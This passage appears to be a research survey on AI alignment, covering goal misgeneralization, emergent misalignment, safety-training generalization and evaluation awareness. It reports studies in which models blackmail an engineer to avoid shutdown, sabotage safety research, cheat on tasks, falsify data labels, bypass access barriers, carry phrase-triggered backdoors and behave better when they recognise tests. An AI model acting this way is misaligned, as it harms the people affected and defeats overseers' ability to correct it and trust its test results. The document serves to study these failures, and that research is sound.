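The clearest effect of size came from a toy experiment that tested whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. The researchers ran an ordinary optimizer, which moves in steps of fixed length, toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The function curved about 50 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its shallowest. They recorded 20,000 of the optimizer's paths and trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each step as a string of digits. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

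Each trained model then started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps, following its own predictions. The models always chose the most probable digit, so variance here means how widely the final points scattered, not how much repeated attempts from one point differed. As models got larger, they ended closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of actions.

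Critics replied that the small models failed because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different objective. They added that the models stopped making progress after a certain point, which also kept their variance down. The setup may also favor variance because the models learned to copy single steps and got no reward for reaching the minimum, so nothing in training directly taught them to recover from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning on long tasks does reward recovery, so a model trained that way might scale differently.

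### Random errors and wrong goals

The most serious criticism is that inconsistent errors are different from incoherent goals. By this measure, a broken model that answers "A" to every question is perfectly coherent, and a skilled poker player might look incoherent because good strategy requires bluffing at random. The measure is also computed only from errors, so it doesn't show how steadily a model pursues a goal when it succeeds.

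Measured incoherence also depends on how a task is scored. In METR's repeated tests on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always failed about a third of the tasks and had mixed results on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, incoherence on a pass-or-fail score would be only about 17%. Such a score treats the repeated failures as systematic, even though GPT-5 may have failed differently on each attempt.

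One argument for the measure is that a competent agent with a wrong goal should tend to miss the intended outcome in the same direction each time, which would show up as bias. Low bias is therefore some evidence against a wrong goal, but only on tasks where that goal would change the AI's behavior. An AI that wanted to gain power would have no obvious reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly. If it were hiding its goal, it would try to do well on tests, and its remaining errors would probably be honest mistakes.

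The questions about being switched off come closer to the risk at issue. On one of them, Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest. For open-ended questions, the researchers converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and found that the replies varied more after longer reasoning. They couldn't measure bias because they had no correct reply to compare them with. The replies are also only statements about behavior, and a model that gives unstable answers about shutdown might still act predictably when someone tries to shut it down.

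Hägele and colleagues also argue that coherent optimizers should be rare because they make up a tiny fraction of all possible systems that change over time. They are a tiny fraction, but so are systems that write grammatical English, and training routinely produces those. Developers are now working hard to make agents that can complete tasks lasting days, which requires at least some ability to stay on course.

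The researchers conceded that some of their wording had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. They now call the measure "error-incoherence" to distinguish it from other kinds of incoherence, and present the results as one piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals the model wasn't trained to pursue. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, because if a model learns to maximize a faulty reward, greater capability should reduce its variance without correcting the fault. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking.

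In these tests of mid-2025 models, errors on tasks with known answers were less consistent when the models reasoned or acted for longer, and larger models didn't reliably fix this. The results don't show how models with much greater capability will fail, because variance can make up a larger share of the error even as the total error shrinks. They also don't refute the power-seeking theorems, which concern what an agent's goals favor rather than how its mistakes are distributed. Even a fairly incoherent agent can gather power, because more power would help with most of its conflicting goals.

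### Consistency of preferences

Measuring preferences tests the money-pump argument more directly. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a single utility scale. The fit improved as models grew, which supports the first prediction. This is consistent with the exam results, since a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make random errors in a long calculation.

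But a consistent ranking in answers to short questions doesn't show that a model acts on that ranking over a long task. The ranking may also depend on how the questions are worded. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which rewording prompts without changing their meaning lowered models' accuracy by up to 12%, and preferences could be just as sensitive. A stronger test would give agents real opportunities to gain resources or avoid shutdown during long tasks, repeat each task with different wording, and count how often the agents make the same choice.

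## Safety training tested in situations it did not cover

Counting an agent's choices across reworded tasks would measure its consistency only in situations that somebody thought to build. Developers face the same limit when they train a model to behave well. They can write examples for some situations, but they release the model into many others. They assume that good behavior learned on the training cases carries over to new ones, and that scores on safety tests show whether it did.

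Image classifiers usually just become less accurate on unfamiliar data. An agent can also remain skillful but pursue the wrong goal.

### Two goals that training never separated

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so its reward had no error to exploit, unlike a learned reward model. But heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level earned the same reward in training, so training on more of these levels would give the agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

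After the coin moved, the agent often still made its way to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation without pursuing the intended goal. If the agent had died or got stuck, that would have been an ordinary failure of ability.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a larger share of the levels each time, and the failure became rarer. If the coin is somewhere else in even one level out of a hundred, an agent that runs to the end misses a little reward, so training can correct it. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could afterward collect coins anywhere in it. The training levels only had to include cases where seeking the coin and running to the end led to different places, even if they didn't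 cover all the test levels.

That remedy requires knowing what the two goals are. In a maze experiment from the same study as CoinRun, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It mostly chose the gem. Whether this is a mistake depends on if the designer cared about shape or color, and the designer may never have thought about it. A language model's training examples are consistent with far more than two rules. For example, "be honest" and "say what the rater will believe" lead to the same answer whenever the rater can check it.

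These failures are a limit of training, because a correct reward doesn't determine what an agent will pursue. Training on more levels of the same kind would not change that.

### Narrow training that spread

In 2025, by contrast, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on a narrow task unexpectedly changed a model's behavior across many unrelated questions. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some proposed that AI should enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect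 emergent misalignment.

The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers chose because they drew striking answers. On a broader set they fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In a later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate reached about 50% on selected questions with the newer GPT-4.1.

In the study's control experiments, models trained on secure code stayed normal, as did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code therefore caused the change only when the assistant was harming a user who hadn't asked for it. In a third comparison, models trained to comply with harmful requests complied more often but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. This suggests that emergent misalignment involves more than losing the habit of refusing.

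In one variant of their experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

Two explanations followed within months. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI broke GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features and found one that was most active on lines spoken by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model less so. On this account, training on flawed code raises the probability that the assistant is a malicious sort of character, and the model then takes on that character's other traits as well. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

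Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why a model trained on bad advice in one subject doesn't limit its bad behavior to that subject. They trained on bad medical advice, which produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behavior on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became misaligned more generally, which fitted the data with smaller changes to the network. This resembles CoinRun, where "go right" may be easier to learn than "find the coin". The two explanations fit together, since switching on a character that already exists in the network takes only a small change.

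Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that misbehavior spread in a similar way without planted harmful answers. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks taken from real training, then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. Standard chat-style safety training made it behave well in chats, but some of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the spread, much as the security-class request had for flawed code.

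### Training meant to spread

If the effects of harmful training can spread that far, the effects of good training might too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to achieve this. The work began with tests in which an AI agent faces a fictional dilemma. In the best-known test, the agent learns from company emails that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

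Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They argue that when the model was put in charge of an email account, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where stories about an AI in this position often end badly. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

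Researchers trained Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured its average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
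| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining almost the same temptation barely helped. The difference between 15% and 3% came from the quality of the responses. Kutasov and colleagues improved the responses by adding instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules while generating the examples, then removing those instructions before training. Quality mattered just as much for the advice data. When they skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the principles Anthropic wrote for it, the rate was 19%.

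In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Yet models trained on this small dataset did as well on the tests as models trained on a dataset 28 times larger that imitated the tests. They also did better on a separate automated audit of other kinds of misbehavior, where training on test-like dilemmas had not reduced misalignment. Two released models show the same difference. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

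A near-zero score on a test does not show that a model behaves well in general if the model was trained on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the test can no longer detect the problem, even though most of the problem remains.

The advice data are more like the tests than their format suggests. In both, someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or escaping oversight. The result shows that a lesson can carry over from giving advice to acting when the moral question is largely the same. Other experiments used training data that differed more from the tests. Training on documents about Claude's principles, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training also helped, even though the tools were useless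 for the task. That fits the idea that the original training had tied good behavior too closely to chats without tools.

The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but this was a mild test because Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that reward harmless behavior. Extensive training on unrelated tasks would be a harder test, and Anthropic did not run it in separate experiments where AI agents designed the alignment training. Kutasov and colleagues also do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models and have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale.

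Kutasov and colleagues found the better datasets by trying many variants and checking them against tests unlike the training data. This search sometimes succeeds, but they say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, which limits their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings.

### When a model recognizes a test

Finding where safety training stops working depends on tests that the training didn't cover. OpenAI built some for GPT-6 Astra after its training was complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in which an agent runs into a barrier such as a denied-access error. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts, and Astra did so in 19%. Another test gave the models extremely hard security puzzles and an opportunity to cheat by attacking a system outside the assignment. Sol made a substantial attack in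 55.4% of attempts, and Astra made none. OpenAI had penalized cheating in other training tasks but had not built training tasks around this test, so the result is good evidence that the training carried over to a new situation, if Astra would have acted the same way outside a test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to represent or state in its output that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the test does not represent ordinary use, however carefully the designers chose the scenario. OpenAI compares such a test to one whose questions were in the training data.

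Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r when it takes a situation to be real, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and recognizes a share a of the tests. The measured rate is then

(1 − a)·r

If r is 2%, a model that recognizes half of the tests will misbehave in 1% of them, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. A model that recognizes 95% of the tests will misbehave in 0.1% of them, so near-complete awareness can hide almost all of its misbehavior.

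Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 attempts, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Awareness at that level could only halve the measured rate under the formula, far too little to explain the gap between Astra and Sol. However, the formula requires the true share of tests that the model recognizes, and its written reasoning shows only part of that share. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, citing Astra's awareness of being tested and a testing period of only three days.

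The problem appears to be growing. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that equal scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as awareness rises. This argument holds if the newer model behaves better when it recognizes a test. The extra signs of awareness could also come from the newer model writing down suspicions that the older model left out of its written reasoning.

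### Looking for awareness inside the network

Researchers also look in a network's internal numbers for signs that it recognizes a test. A 2025 study by Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues reported that these signs grow with model size as a power law. It mostly used one or two sizes from each family of models, so it could easily have missed a bend in the trend within a family. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) covers 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5.

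Manek used a probe, a simple calculation that tries to read one fact from a network's internal numbers.

1. Run the model on 203 pairs of examples, one labeled as a test and the other as real use.
2. At each layer, average the internal numbers for each label. The difference between the two averages is a direction.
3. Run the model on prompts from a separate benchmark, and score each by how far its internal numbers lie along that direction.
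4. Compute the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 means the probe has learned nothing, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

The best AUROC in the Qwen family rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59, so no single power law describes both families.

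The signal's location also changed. The probe worked best about 96% of the way through the layers in the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but 2–3% of the way through in those with 14 and 32 billion. In Gemma 2, the best layer also moved earlier at the largest size, from 98% to 30%, but in the two Llama 3.2 models it was in the middle. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the difference between testing and real use more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available in the early layers. If so, making a test's task harder would do little to disguise the test.

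The early peak may reflect the benchmark's wording rather than anything like recognition. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 48 layers, so a depth of 2.1% is the first layer, and Manek measured the activations entering each layer. At that point the network has not yet combined information from different tokens, so a probe can detect only which tokens a prompt contains.

Manek lists other limits. All the prompts came from one benchmark, no model between 7 and 14 billion parameters was available to locate the shift, and the largest models were far smaller than today's leading ones. A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. The smallest Llama model had the highest AUROC, 0.87, but when Manek asked it directly whether prompts came from tests, it was right 51% of the time, and only 60% of its answers were usable.

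### Changing the representation or the test

Researchers have to change a representation to find out whether it affects behavior. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did this before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misalignment on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The team used steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the network's internal numbers while the model writes. When they suppressed directions associated with recognizing a test, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, though still in fewer than 10% of attempts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same case, Nanda (2025) pointed out that this simple technique was more effective than complicated ones.

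The 0% was therefore partly a result of the model recognizing the test and partly a result of training, since Sonnet 4.5 is the model that had practiced on test-like dilemmas. The two causes may be connected, because practice on thousands of artificial dilemmas could teach a model to recognize them.

Steering could itself cause some misbehavior, because it puts the network into a state that ordinary use may never produce. Steering by the same amount in random directions helps check for this. A direction may also have more than one function. If it represents "this looks fake", suppressing it could make a model worse at noticing a real fraud, which would look like worse values.

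The alternative is to make the test more realistic without changing the model. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent and removed the final turn of each conversation. Astra and Sol each wrote a new final turn, with another AI simulating the tool responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. To check the realism, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

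Even so, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown any, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could. Tasks from OpenAI's own staff may also differ from those of outside customers.

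Recognizing a test doesn't always improve behavior, either, because a model may be more careless when it believes nothing around it is real. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, despite its clean record on OpenAI's puzzle test. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, these results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies mistakenly described parts of a real environment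 as simulated before acting outside their limits.
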